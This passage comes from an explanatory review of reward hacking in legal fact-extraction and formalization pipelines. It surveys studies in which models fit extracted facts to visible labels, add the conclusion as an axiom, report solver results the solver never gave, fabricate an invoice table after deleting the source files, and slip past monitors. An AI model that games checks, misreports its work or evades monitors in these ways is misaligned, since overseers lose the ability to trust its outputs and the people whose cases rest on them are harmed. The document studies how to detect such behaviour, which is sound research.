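Wang and colleagues did not test an empty extractor. The comparison follows from the label counts and from how the solver treats an empty premise. Their baseline, which always chooses the most common label, also scores 48%, although the label totals they report add up to 500 examples, not 610.

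Strict labelling made it more rewarding to extract no facts. When the researchers relabelled the contracts by formal logic instead of ordinary legal interpretation, 89 examples became neutral and only 18 stopped being neutral. Requiring every conclusion to follow strictly from the text will tend to create more neutral examples, which an agent can get right by extracting no facts.

The two low-scoring pipelines may still have been more useful than an empty extractor, because they could get some entailments and contradictions right, which an empty extractor never does. Balanced accuracy shows this difference because it averages the accuracy on each label. The empty extractor scores 100% on neutral examples and zero on the other two labels, so its balanced accuracy is 33%. On a yes-or-no dataset, it is 50%, whatever the mix of labels.

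### Right answers with errors behind them

Real legal agents often reach the right answer despite making errors along the way. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent design and language model on questions of Chinese law. A language model checked each agent's whole trajectory (its reasoning, tool use and final answer) for 27 kinds of error. Substantive errors included citing a statute that doesn't exist, inventing a fact and leaving out an important one. Procedural errors included misreading a search result and settling on a conclusion too early.

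On average, 68% of correct answers to objective questions had at least one substantive error in the trajectory, and 37% had at least one procedural error. The substantive rate ranged only from 61% to 78% across systems. The procedural rate ranged from 7% to 85%, so it depends much more on how developers build the agent and which model they use.

A single error was enough to count, whether or not it affected the answer. The questions were also unusually hard. For closed-ended questions, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the correct answers on such questions. The judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of its decisions. The 68% is not an estimate of how often a legal formalization pipeline has wrong facts behind a right outcome, because the agents did not write formal facts for an evaluator.

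Across all answers, right and wrong, substantive errors appeared in 82% of trajectories for legal-knowledge questions and 81% for predicting judgments. The 68% figure may come from different questions, so the comparison is rough. If the questions are similar enough, about two in three trajectories with a correct answer contain a substantive error, compared with about four in five overall. That is a small difference, given that many benchmarks check only whether the answer is correct.

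### Labels that are hard to match by accident

Outcome labels can still be strong evidence if the agent can't see them, if they vary across related questions, or if they are numbers. Suppose an honest extractor's facts produce the exact tax due 90% of the time, and a wrong fact list does so one time in a thousand. One match then favours the honest extractor by 900 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten matches on yes-or-no questions with evenly split labels.

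GPT-4o's results on the SARA calculations show how informative a numeric label can be. Kordjamshidi and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-4o got about 10% of cases right when it calculated the tax itself, and about 82% when it translated the case for the Prolog solver. It showed the least sign of having memorised the dataset, and people had written the rules, so GPT-4o could not have built the answers into them. It probably could not have reached 82% without extracting most of the relevant facts.

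Several related questions can make a yes-or-no label more informative. Gupta, Singh and Gardner's *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) trained a parser to translate the same phrase the same way wherever it appeared in related inputs. Combined with a formal language designed to make this easier, the method beat the best earlier result by 10 percentage points on a dataset of statements about images.

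A legal pipeline could test a fact list by using it to answer several questions about a case. If Mara has a right to receive her playlists but not to have them erased, an empty list gives the right answer about erasure and the wrong answer about receiving them. The designer could also change one detail of the story, such as whether she has a contract, and check that the fact list and the outcome change with it. An agent that can see all the labels could still look for a list that fits them, but each added question leaves fewer lists to choose from.

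Checking the outcome against even a well-chosen label can reject accurate facts. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that 95 of 124 wrong answers came from faithful formalizations, as classified by a language-model judge. In a constructed legal example, Mara requests her taste profile. The label is `false`, but an accurate extraction gives `true` because the rule doesn't require that she provided the data. A gate that checks only the label would discard the accurate facts and accept an empty list.

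## Telling reward hacking from error, abstention and honest revision

An empty fact list that passes a label gate can come from reward hacking, a software fault, or a correct reading of a text with nothing relevant in it. The evaluator returns the same outcome in all three cases, so a reviewer needs evidence from outside the list to find the cause, such as the agent's raw output or what it writes when the label is different.

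### Five ways to get an empty list

In a parsing failure, the agent extracts facts but the software loses them on the way to the evaluator. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a related fault in a system that rated code from 1 to 5. A second model, the optimizer, rewrote the rating model's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the rating model returned prose without any scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the earlier, scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. In a legal pipeline, a parser that turned unreadable output into an empty list could raise the match rate in the same way if most cases were labelled false. The raw output would still contain the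 missing facts.

A text may also contain no facts that the rules use. If a complaint is about a late parcel, an empty list is the correct extraction for the Article 20 rule. A second reader who hasn't seen the label should also find no relevant facts.

A cautious agent finds possible facts but leaves them out because the text is unclear, and developers can train a legal model to do this. The agent's notes or reasoning should mention the unclear passages, and it should list the same facts when the text states them plainly.

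An agent can also omit facts because it misreads its instructions. If the designer asks for the "disputed" facts, the agent may return nothing for a case in which the parties agree on all the facts. This kind of omission should recur in similar cases whatever their labels, and disappear when the designer rewords the prompt.

An agent fits to the label when it leaves facts out because the outcome has to be false to match the label. If the labelled outcome had been true, the agent would have listed different facts.

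These causes can combine. An agent might cite caution to call a contract "ambiguous" when the label is false but accept the same wording when the label is true, so that its caution depends on the label.

### Changing only the label

The most direct test for label-fitting is to keep the text, rules and prompt fixed, change the label the agent sees, and run it again. Language models vary from run to run, so the designer needs many runs with each label. The effect of the label on empty lists is

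Δ = P(F = ∅ | text, label false) − P(F = ∅ | text, label true).

Suppose the agent reads Mara's request for her playlists 20 times with each label. It returns an empty list 14 times when the label is false and once when the label is true, so Δ is 70% − 5% = 65 percentage points. If it also returns an empty list in one of 20 runs with no label, the false label is causing the empty lists. A parser that fails on one run in ten would produce empty lists equally often with both labels, and Δ would be close to zero.

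Researchers already use this design to study hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) samples a model with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and counts the cue as influential if it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, switched to the option a hint suggested. The average rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. These models only had to pick an option, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would rewrite a fact list, but they do show that a visible answer can influence many models.

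A capable agent may notice that a label contradicts the text and suspect a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing what a model believed instead of what its prompt said. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents saying that the grader rewards task completion, and another on documents saying that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the completion documents and 9% after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

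The label test misses an agent that returns an empty list every time. Training could produce such an agent if most labels were false, and changing one label afterwards would not change its output. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* defines "misspecified-reward exploitation" as behaviour that training reinforced because the reward function scored it too highly. Diagnosing it requires knowing the training history. The post distinguishes this from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task that the prompt sets, whatever the cause. An agent that always returns an empty list may have learned to do so through misspecified-reward exploitation, without ever looking at a label. To find out, a developer could train a second copy on a more even mix of labels and compare the two.

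### Comparing the score with the work

The second test is whether the score rises while faithfulness falls. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which a program can measure both the score and the real work. In each episode, an agent has at most 30 actions to match fictional orders, usually four, with their delivery records. For each order, it records what happened and how much arrived, and cites the evidence. It also chooses which orders its report covers, and the visible score is the share of those orders that it has marked complete. The agent can therefore raise its score by dropping unfinished orders from the report, or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

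Kezendirane defines true progress T as the share of required orders with a correct entry, and the gap as G = proxy − T, where the proxy is the visible score. Honest mistakes can also produce a positive gap, as three scripted episodes with six orders illustrate:

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Gap | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
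| Did three and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three and dropped the rest from the scope | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column separates the honest failure from the two exploits. A program replays the episode, undoes the suspected manipulation by restoring the dropped orders or clearing the unsupported completion marks, and recomputes the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had inflated it.

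A reviewer with an accurate fact list can make the same repair in a legal pipeline. When Mara requests her taste profile and the label is false, restoring the four deleted facts changes the outcome to true, so the match depended on the deletion. For the customer with no contract and no consent, restoring the three missing facts leaves the outcome false, so the match did not depend on the deletion, but the agent still scored 1 without extracting anything. The repair does not reveal this, but the gap between score and faithfulness does, because faithfulness, measured as the share of accurate facts that appear in the list, is 0.

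A gap alone doesn't prove that an agent gamed the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that a faulty scoring method can produce a misleading score without any strategic behaviour, and that a suspicious act may have no effect on the score.

An empty scope scores zero in Kezendirane's task, so an agent can't pass by dropping every order. A legal pipeline could likewise give no credit for an empty fact list. This guard is simple, but an agent can easily get around it by keeping one finished order and scoring 1.0, or by keeping three of the four Article 20 conditions and still reaching false. A legal version would also penalise an agent when an empty list is correct.

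### Whether a second model can tell the difference

Kezendirane also tested whether a monitor, a second model that reads the record of an episode, could separate exploits from honest failures. A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 episodes. Fourteen contained an attempt at one of the two exploits, 35 were honest failures, nine were honest successes, and the analysis excluded the other two. The controls for the exploits were the 29 honest failures in which the visible score exceeded true progress.

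The AUC in the table below is the probability that a monitor gives a random exploit a higher suspicion score than a random control, counting ties as half. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5. One prompt named the two forbidden actions, while the other defined manipulation by its effect on the score. All monitors saw the full log and a list of the changes each action made.

| Monitor and prompt | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
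|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, named actions | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B, effect on score | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B, named actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, effect on score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect on score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt for the 8B monitor led to fewer missed exploits but more false alarms. Gemini did better, with a score of 0.80, but there were so few exploits that the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules outperformed every model because they checked for exactly the two known exploits.

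They did not work against a third hack, which no rule or prompt named. An agent can raise the share of orders completed by adding easy, irrelevant orders to the scope and completing them. Gemini flagged none of 25 scripted examples, even with the prompt about effects, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. The 8B monitor, given the log but not the list of changes, flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 honest failures, but every explanation it gave wrongly stated that the agent had removed orders.

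The 8B monitor's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. With the named-actions prompt, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes in a later set of episodes from a 3B agent. The visible score was below true progress in 160 of the 162 failures.

These results come from one artificial task with small agents, and stronger monitors may do better. Gemini's failure is still a warning for legal pipelines, where a monitor could correctly report that a fact list leaves out the contract but classify the omission as incomplete work. Kezendirane also notes that labels based on behaviour cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

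### Reading the reasoning and the edits

The third test is whether the agent's reasoning or edit history refers to the label. A statement such as "the answer must be false, so I'll leave out the contract" is strong evidence of reward hacking. It is also strong evidence if the agent lists four facts, sees the evaluator return true when the label is false, and then submits an empty list without rereading the text.

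Agents don't always state their reasons. In evaluations by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. How often a model appears to admit a hack also depends on what counts as an admission. In one setting in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the hack was to sort users by trust level and answer them differently, and models trained by reinforcement learning rarely stated that strategy in their reasoning. Their admission rate was much higher under a broader definition that counted admitting to flattering a user for any reason other than the truth.

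An agent may explain a hack without admitting to one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding from the Reward Hacking Benchmark that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presented as legitimate problem-solving. In a legal pipeline, the agent might write that "only material facts belong in the list", which a search for words like "cheat" would miss.

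*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers repetition as further evidence of intent. In its games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a model that misreads an instruction also repeats its error. Comparing results under true and false labels would distinguish intent from misreading.

| Cause of the empty list | Does changing the label change the list? | Can it raise the score while lowering faithfulness? | What the records are likely to show |
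|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing failure | No | Yes, by luck | Facts in the raw output that never reached the evaluator |
| No relevant facts | No | No | A second reader also finds none |
| Caution | No | Yes, by luck | Notes about uncertain passages |
| Misread instruction | No | Yes, by luck | The same omission under both labels |
| Fitting to the label | Yes | Yes | Deletion after a mismatch, possibly with no stated reason |

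### Whether reward hacking requires intent

Formal definitions leave intent out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two measures, a proxy and the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected score on the proxy and J₂ the expected score on the true objective. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true objective prefers the other. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true objective ranks them the other way round.

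A label gate fits this definition. Suppose an honest extractor matches 90 of 100 labels and gets 90 fact lists right, while a label-fitter matches all 100 labels and gets 40 lists right. The label-fitter scores higher on the gate but lower on faithfulness. A designer can tell from this that the gate could reward worse work, but not whether any particular list is a hack.

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, two measures are unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that condition too restrictive and proposes a threshold for true performance. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy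 does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. Suppose the reference extractor gets 70 of 100 fact lists right. If the extractor with the highest match rate gets 75 right and fits the other 25 to their labels, the gate isn't hackable under this definition, though a person whose case is among the 25 could reasonably say it had been hacked.

Other researchers look for knowing exploitation. METR bases its account of cheating partly on awareness, because the models could recognise that their behaviour went against the user's intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. For evaluations, NIST instead considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood, because that is what matters for the validity of a measurement. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise requires only an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward.

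Much of this disagreement comes from using "reward hacking" both to question a score and to judge an agent. We can assess whether a pipeline's 95% match rate means anything without knowing what the agent intended, but to decide whether to trust the same agent with another task, we need to know why it left facts out. Wahi's optimizer, for example, promoted a broken prompt because the measured error fell. That is reward hacking if a gap between score and purpose is enough, but nothing in the account suggests that any model knew the parser would record a 3.

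A causal standard is more practical than either extreme. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In a legal pipeline, a fact list would count as fitted if the label made the agent depart from what the text supports. A designer can test this with repeated runs, without settling whether a language model has intentions.

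### Inventing failures for no gain

An agent can distort the record even when it has nothing to gain. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of a simple board game and a menu of guards, which are small programs that block or repair bad moves. The score was the share of games with no remaining failure. In the main test every move was legal, so the score was already perfect. In 15 of 60 runs, the models still added a guard against a "special-rule violation" that had never occurred. They cited repeated moves to the same square, which the game allowed. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 runs.

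The models invented violations only when three conditions were all met: the games contained a pattern that resembled a familiar rule, the prompt left open whether other rules existed, and the instructions presupposed failures. When any one of these conditions was removed, the models invented no violations.

The guard also appeared when models revised their choices over four rounds with neutral instructions and the system kept every addition that didn't lower the score. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 runs had added it. No runs added it when a new guard had to fix a confirmed failure.

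Wang and colleagues conclude that the useless guard was not reward hacking, because it neither raised the score nor harmed play. Legal prompts can create similar pressure. The prompt "List the facts that defeat the claim" implies that such facts exist, so a model may invent one, much as models add unsupported axioms when they formalize contracts. If the model still invents the fact when the label changes, but not when the prompt is neutral, the prompt's wording probably caused it.

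### Passes that are unearned but not hacks

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a paper from Scale AI, sorts 3,810 passing attempts into legitimate passes, unearned passes and unearned violations. A pass is unearned if it does not reflect the ability that the task should measure. It is classed as a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed or misrepresented the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. If an act is deceptive by nature, no separate proof of intent is required.

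In one unearned pass, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the one the task specified. In another, an agent that had retrieved only the opening lines of an article declared that an artwork was number 17 on the article's list and added an unsupported gallery number. The researchers thought it had probably made these details up, but there was no evidence that doing so had exploited a weakness in the grader. The agent that chose an arbitrary constant to match the visible start of a hash did commit a violation, because the constant had no other justification.

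People sometimes disagree about whether an attempt is reward hacking. Two of the authors independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. In all eight disagreements, the same author judged the attempt more harshly.

If an empty fact list passes the check and nothing suggests that the agent fitted it to the label, the pass is unearned. The designer should fix the check, but does not yet have grounds to say the agent cheated.

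### Correcting a real mistake after a mismatch

Suppose an agent overlooks Mara's subscription contract, and the evaluator returns false when the label is true. The agent rereads the case, finds the contract and adds it to the extracted facts. This revision depends on the label and raises the score, and the edit history may mention the mismatch. But it is an honest revision, because the text supports the new fact and the extraction is now more faithful to the case. A rule against any reference to the label would wrongly forbid it.

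A designer can distinguish honest revision from label-fitting by reporting a false mismatch on a case that the agent extracted correctly. An honest agent rereads the text and keeps its facts, while a label-fitting agent changes them to remove the mismatch.

Honest revision can still leave a misleading score. An agent that rereads only after a mismatch never revisits incorrect fact lists that happen to produce the labelled outcome, so those errors remain even when the match rate reaches 100%.

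### When the label is wrong

A wrong label puts a faithful agent at a disadvantage. Wahi reports that software reversed some contract reviewers' decisions when loading them. An optimizer then deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label. This raised the score but made the rules worse, and there was no sign that the optimizer had detected the labelling error.

Deferring to a label can be reasonable. Suppose 99% of labels are right, an agent's own outcomes are right 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the agent and the label disagree when exactly one is wrong. The agent alone is wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, and the label alone with probability 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so about 96% of mismatches are the agent's mistake. A mismatch therefore gives the agent a good reason to reread the case, but not to delete a contract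 from the extracted facts if it still finds that contract on rereading.

The agent needs some way to report the conflict. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems whose checkers or test data were defective. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or modified the test files, even if its solution was correct. This definition depends on what the agent did, so Gomez didn't have to prove intent.

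| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither a policy nor a reporting tool | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the share of problems solved did not change significantly. A legal pipeline could let an agent submit faithful facts with a note that they conflict with the label, but this would work only if the gate did not discard the submission as a failure.

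Designers can also mislabel cases on purpose. Wahi's evaluation suites include canary cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A legal canary might pair a clear case with the wrong label. If an agent's outcome matched that label, it would warrant investigation, though an ordinary extraction error could also produce a match.

### Choosing favourable facts by design

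Nguyen and colleagues suggest that systems built on PROLEG could help lawyers select and present facts that lead to a desired conclusion. Such a tool would behave like a label-fitter. Its output would change with the desired outcome, it would leave out unhelpful facts, and its reasoning would refer to the client's goal. But it would be doing what its user wants, and the user would know that the selection is partial.

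The tests for label-fitting therefore apply only when the task is to represent the case neutrally. If someone gives the advocate's list to a court's decision system as a complete account, the list becomes a misrepresentation, because a closed-world evaluator treats any fact missing from it as false.

An advocate's tool can still hack its objective. If its developers reward it only for reaching the client's preferred outcome, it may invent a payment or a consent form, leaving the lawyer with a winning argument that no evidence supports.

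## What experiments on formalization and extraction have found

The GDPR pipeline's developers saw agents empty their fact lists but did not count how often this happened. Other researchers have counted related behaviour, mostly in fields other than law. Examples include adding a premise to make a proof work and inventing a software package so that tests pass.

### Proving an answer set in advance

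*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with a few English premises and a conclusion. The model had to decide whether the premises proved the conclusion (true), refuted it (false) or did neither (uncertain). It wrote the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem in Lean 4, a language whose compiler checks proofs, and then tried to prove the theorem or its negation.

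Lean checks every step of the proof but cannot check whether the axioms match the English. It corresponds to the evaluator in a legal pipeline, and the axioms correspond to the rules and extracted facts. If a model added the conclusion as an axiom, the proof would compile. The researchers define "formalization gaming" as an error that lets a proof compile that a faithful translation would not have allowed. This definition does not depend on intent, and it excludes mistakes that hinder a proof.

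In the one-step design, the model writes the axioms, theorem and proof together. If the code doesn't compile, the model sees the error messages and can revise it, for up to three attempts in all. The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline prompt let the model choose its answer. The directed prompt named the answer to prove, and each problem ran once with "true" and once with "false" as the target. The model could reply "Failure" if it found no proof. The nudged prompt was the same as the directed one, except that it warned that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the worked example of a failure.

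A directed prompt is much like a visible label, because the model knows the required answer while it writes the axioms. Each model had 1,818 runs with the directed prompt, counting both targets and three repetitions. In 1,116 of them the target was wrong, either because the opposite was true or because the premises settled nothing. The same numbers apply to the nudged prompt. The researchers' error counts show how often the models proved a wrong target:

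| Model and prompt | Runs with a wrong target | Wrong target proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, directed | 1,116 | 49 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5, nudged | 1,116 | 73 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, directed | 1,116 | 55 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, nudged | 1,116 | 61 | 5.5% |

Even these low figures overstate the gaming, because some problems were faulty. In one group, the premises state both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so any conclusion follows from a faithful translation. In FOLIO, the larger of the two datasets, each model at first proved both "true" and "false" for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the prompt. After the researchers removed eight faulty problems, the range fell to between 0 and 4.

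The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 124 wrong answers from the one-step runs. Of the 29 it classed as unfaithful, 11 relied on common-sense knowledge that the premises didn't contain, and only two used the conclusion as an axiom. The nudge may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers with that prompt were unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 for the other two prompts together.

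Experiments with the one-step design found no systematic gaming. Between 87% and 99% of outputs compiled, so an inability to write Lean doesn't explain the lack of gaming. With the baseline prompt, 94% to 98% of the models' "true" and "false" answers were correct, and the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases.

This is good evidence that the two models seldom force a proof of something wrong. It is weaker evidence about pipelines with a label gate, where the label is usually right. The researchers looked for gaming mainly in wrong answers and in problems where a model proved both targets, and neither sign appears when a model reaches the right answer through a distorted axiom. They also sampled correct answers, but acknowledge that they may have missed some distortions. A label-gated pipeline keeps only outputs that match their labels, so any successful gaming would be among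 the outputs that are hardest to catch this way. The models also had little reason to game the task, since the prompts offered no reward for a finished proof and accepted "Failure" as a reply.

The judge also missed some distortions. In one problem, it did not flag that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 concluded "uncertain" in its reasoning but answered "true", when the correct answer was "false". The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six that missed an error, as well as some false alarms.

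### Separating the translation from the proof

In the two-step design, the model first writes only the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second step, it receives this code and the original English, and replaces the placeholder with a proof. The prompt forbids changes to the axioms and theorem, but the model can still change them because it returns the complete code.

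GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 two-step runs, or about 12%. Two of these runs involved faulty problems, and the judge sorted the other 105. GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom in 59 of them, added common-sense knowledge in 17, invented something with no basis in 13, and created a contradiction in 12. It usually added axioms after trying to find a real proof. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, and the others took 1.31.

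DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two of its 909 runs. Its errors were already present after the first step, as one problem about the Olympics illustrates. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking the place to the event.

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place. When it couldn't prove the conclusion, it added it as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway.

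Comparing the code from the two steps catches GPT-5's axiom, because it appears only in the second version. The comparison misses DeepSeek-R1's altered premise, which is in both versions. Only a comparison with the English could reveal that change, and the judge that made this comparison missed it. A legal pipeline that saved a copy of the fact list straight after extraction would have the same limitation. The copy would expose an agent that deleted Mara's contract after seeing an unwanted outcome, but not one that left the contract out from the start, because the contract would then be missing from both lists.

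A score based only on answers would have rewarded the wrong model here. DeepSeek-R1 reported the correct answer, "true". GPT-5 had a proof that compiled but reported "uncertain" because it identified the axiom it had added as illegitimate.

Many of GPT-5's additions count as gaming under the researchers' definition, since they made a proof compile that would otherwise have failed. They are harder to call reward hacking, because GPT-5 had no label to match and, in the Olympics case, did not use the false proof to support its answer. The second step also required a complete proof even when none existed, and the correct answer to about a third of the FOLIO problems is "uncertain". The researchers note that the second step could not send a bad translation back to the first, which may also have encouraged additions.

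The two-step design also made the results less stable. Models gave the same answer in all three runs for 61% to 72% of problems, compared with 79% to 98% in the one-step design. In one run, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and in another as a claim about everyone. Some wrong answers therefore come from ordinary variation in translation and are not evidence that the model was trying to complete a proof.

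### Three ways to classify a contract clause

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang and colleagues used strict logic to relabel the non-disclosure agreements described earlier. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Most disagreements were between entailment and neutral, because it was often unclear whether a conclusion needed an assumption the contract didn't state.

Wang and colleagues then compared three methods:

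- In direct classification, the model reads the clause and the hypothesis and names the label. They tried this with two prompts, one containing the annotators' guidelines and the other the instructions for formalizing, but with only a label as output.
- In formal reasoning by the language model, the model translates both texts into logic. It is then told to run the solver on the translation and report the result.
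- In formal reasoning by the solver, the program Z3 actually runs on the translation and computes the label.

| Model | Direct, guidelines | Direct, formalizing instructions | Model classifies its own logic | Z3 runs the logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
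| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Three of the five models did best when they wrote out the logic and then classified it. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better when they answered directly from the guidelines. Every model did worse with the formalizing instructions but no formal output than with the guidelines.

All five language models were more accurate when they read their own logic than Z3 was when it ran that logic, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. Unusable programs explain only part of this gap. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, and Z3 was still 8.5 points less accurate.

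The two approaches also made different mistakes. When the models answered directly from the guidelines, they labelled neutral examples as entailment in 12% to 30% of all cases, apparently because they supplied the missing assumptions themselves. Z3 cannot add assumptions, and it tended to make the opposite mistake. It returned "neutral" for examples of entailment in 5% to 27% of cases, often because the translation lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed.

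The models in this study had no label to aim for, but their translations still left out information needed for the proof. An agent that deleted premises to reach a neutral label would produce the same result, so a high rate of wrong "neutral" answers is not by itself a sign of gaming.

### Reporting a result the solver never gave

When the models classified their own logic, they often reported entailment or contradiction where Z3, given the same logic, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The model answers by informal reasoning but presents the answer as if it had run the formal program.

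In a hypothetical version of the earlier example about spoken information, the translation includes the rule that the contract covers information in every recorded form but omits whether speech is such a form. Z3 returns "neutral". The model assumes that speech counts and reports that the solver found entailment. A reader who sees a page of logic followed by a label will naturally assume that the logic produced the label.

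All five models did this, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded. The opposite failure was much rarer. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, Z3 correctly found entailment or contradiction and the model missed it, usually because the model overlooked a constraint implied by the logic.

Every language model was more accurate when it classified its own logic than when Z3 did, so a team choosing between these methods by accuracy alone would let the model do it. But the formal premises may then have little to do with the answers, and removing a premise might not change the answer. Running the solver prevents this, but it doesn't prevent an agent from emptying the facts.

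Scope laundering is unfaithful reporting, but the study does not show that it is reward hacking, because the models did not see the labels and were not rewarded for matching them. They may have been unable to work out what Z3 would return, and so answered from their own reading of the contract.

The formalization prompt's ban on degenerate solutions is more directly relevant to vacuous results. Wang and colleagues included it to make the translations more robust, but they did not compare results with and without it, so the study cannot show how often a model would otherwise use such a shortcut or whether the ban works. They separately checked for contradictory premises but describe no similar check for empty ones.

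Another instruction made omissions harder to judge. Before translating anything, the model had to select only the clauses relevant to the hypothesis. This is sensible for a long contract, and lawyers work the same way, but it means that a missing clause is not necessarily an error. If a similar legal agent could see the label, it could omit the clause that decided the case and describe it as irrelevant.

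### An invoice table written without the invoices

The closest observed case of falsified extraction comes from a study of agents that use a computer through a text terminal. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models for this work by rewarding only the final outcome. They found two clear cases of reward hacking in what they call a light check of one of these models, TMAX-9B, on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test tasks.

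In one case, an agent had to process a set of financial documents and extract invoice data into a table, but it accidentally deleted the originals. After confirming that they were gone, it made what it called a "pragmatic decision" and created placeholder files with the old names, then wrote the invoice table by hand. Its plan also included a script that would have processed the documents if they still existed. The agent justified this by saying that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state" and that it knew the correct amounts from its earlier analysis. The task's automatic check gave it a score of zero.

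This resembles fitting facts to a label in that the agent could no longer extract anything but still presented a table as extracted data, because of what it expected to be checked. It differs in that the agent never saw the expected table, deleted the documents by accident, and may have remembered some real amounts. An agent that empties a fact list to reach a known label still has the case text and chooses not to use it.

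The zero fits the earlier point that numeric labels are hard to match without the right facts.

In the other case, the agent had to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's own code instead. In its reasoning, the agent first said that the solution "cheats" and needed fixing, then argued that the instructions didn't prohibit it. This run also scored zero.

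Both cases are reward hacking in the wider sense used here, although neither attempt succeeded. Two examples from a light check are not enough to estimate how often the behaviour occurs or to show whether the training caused it. Ivison and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

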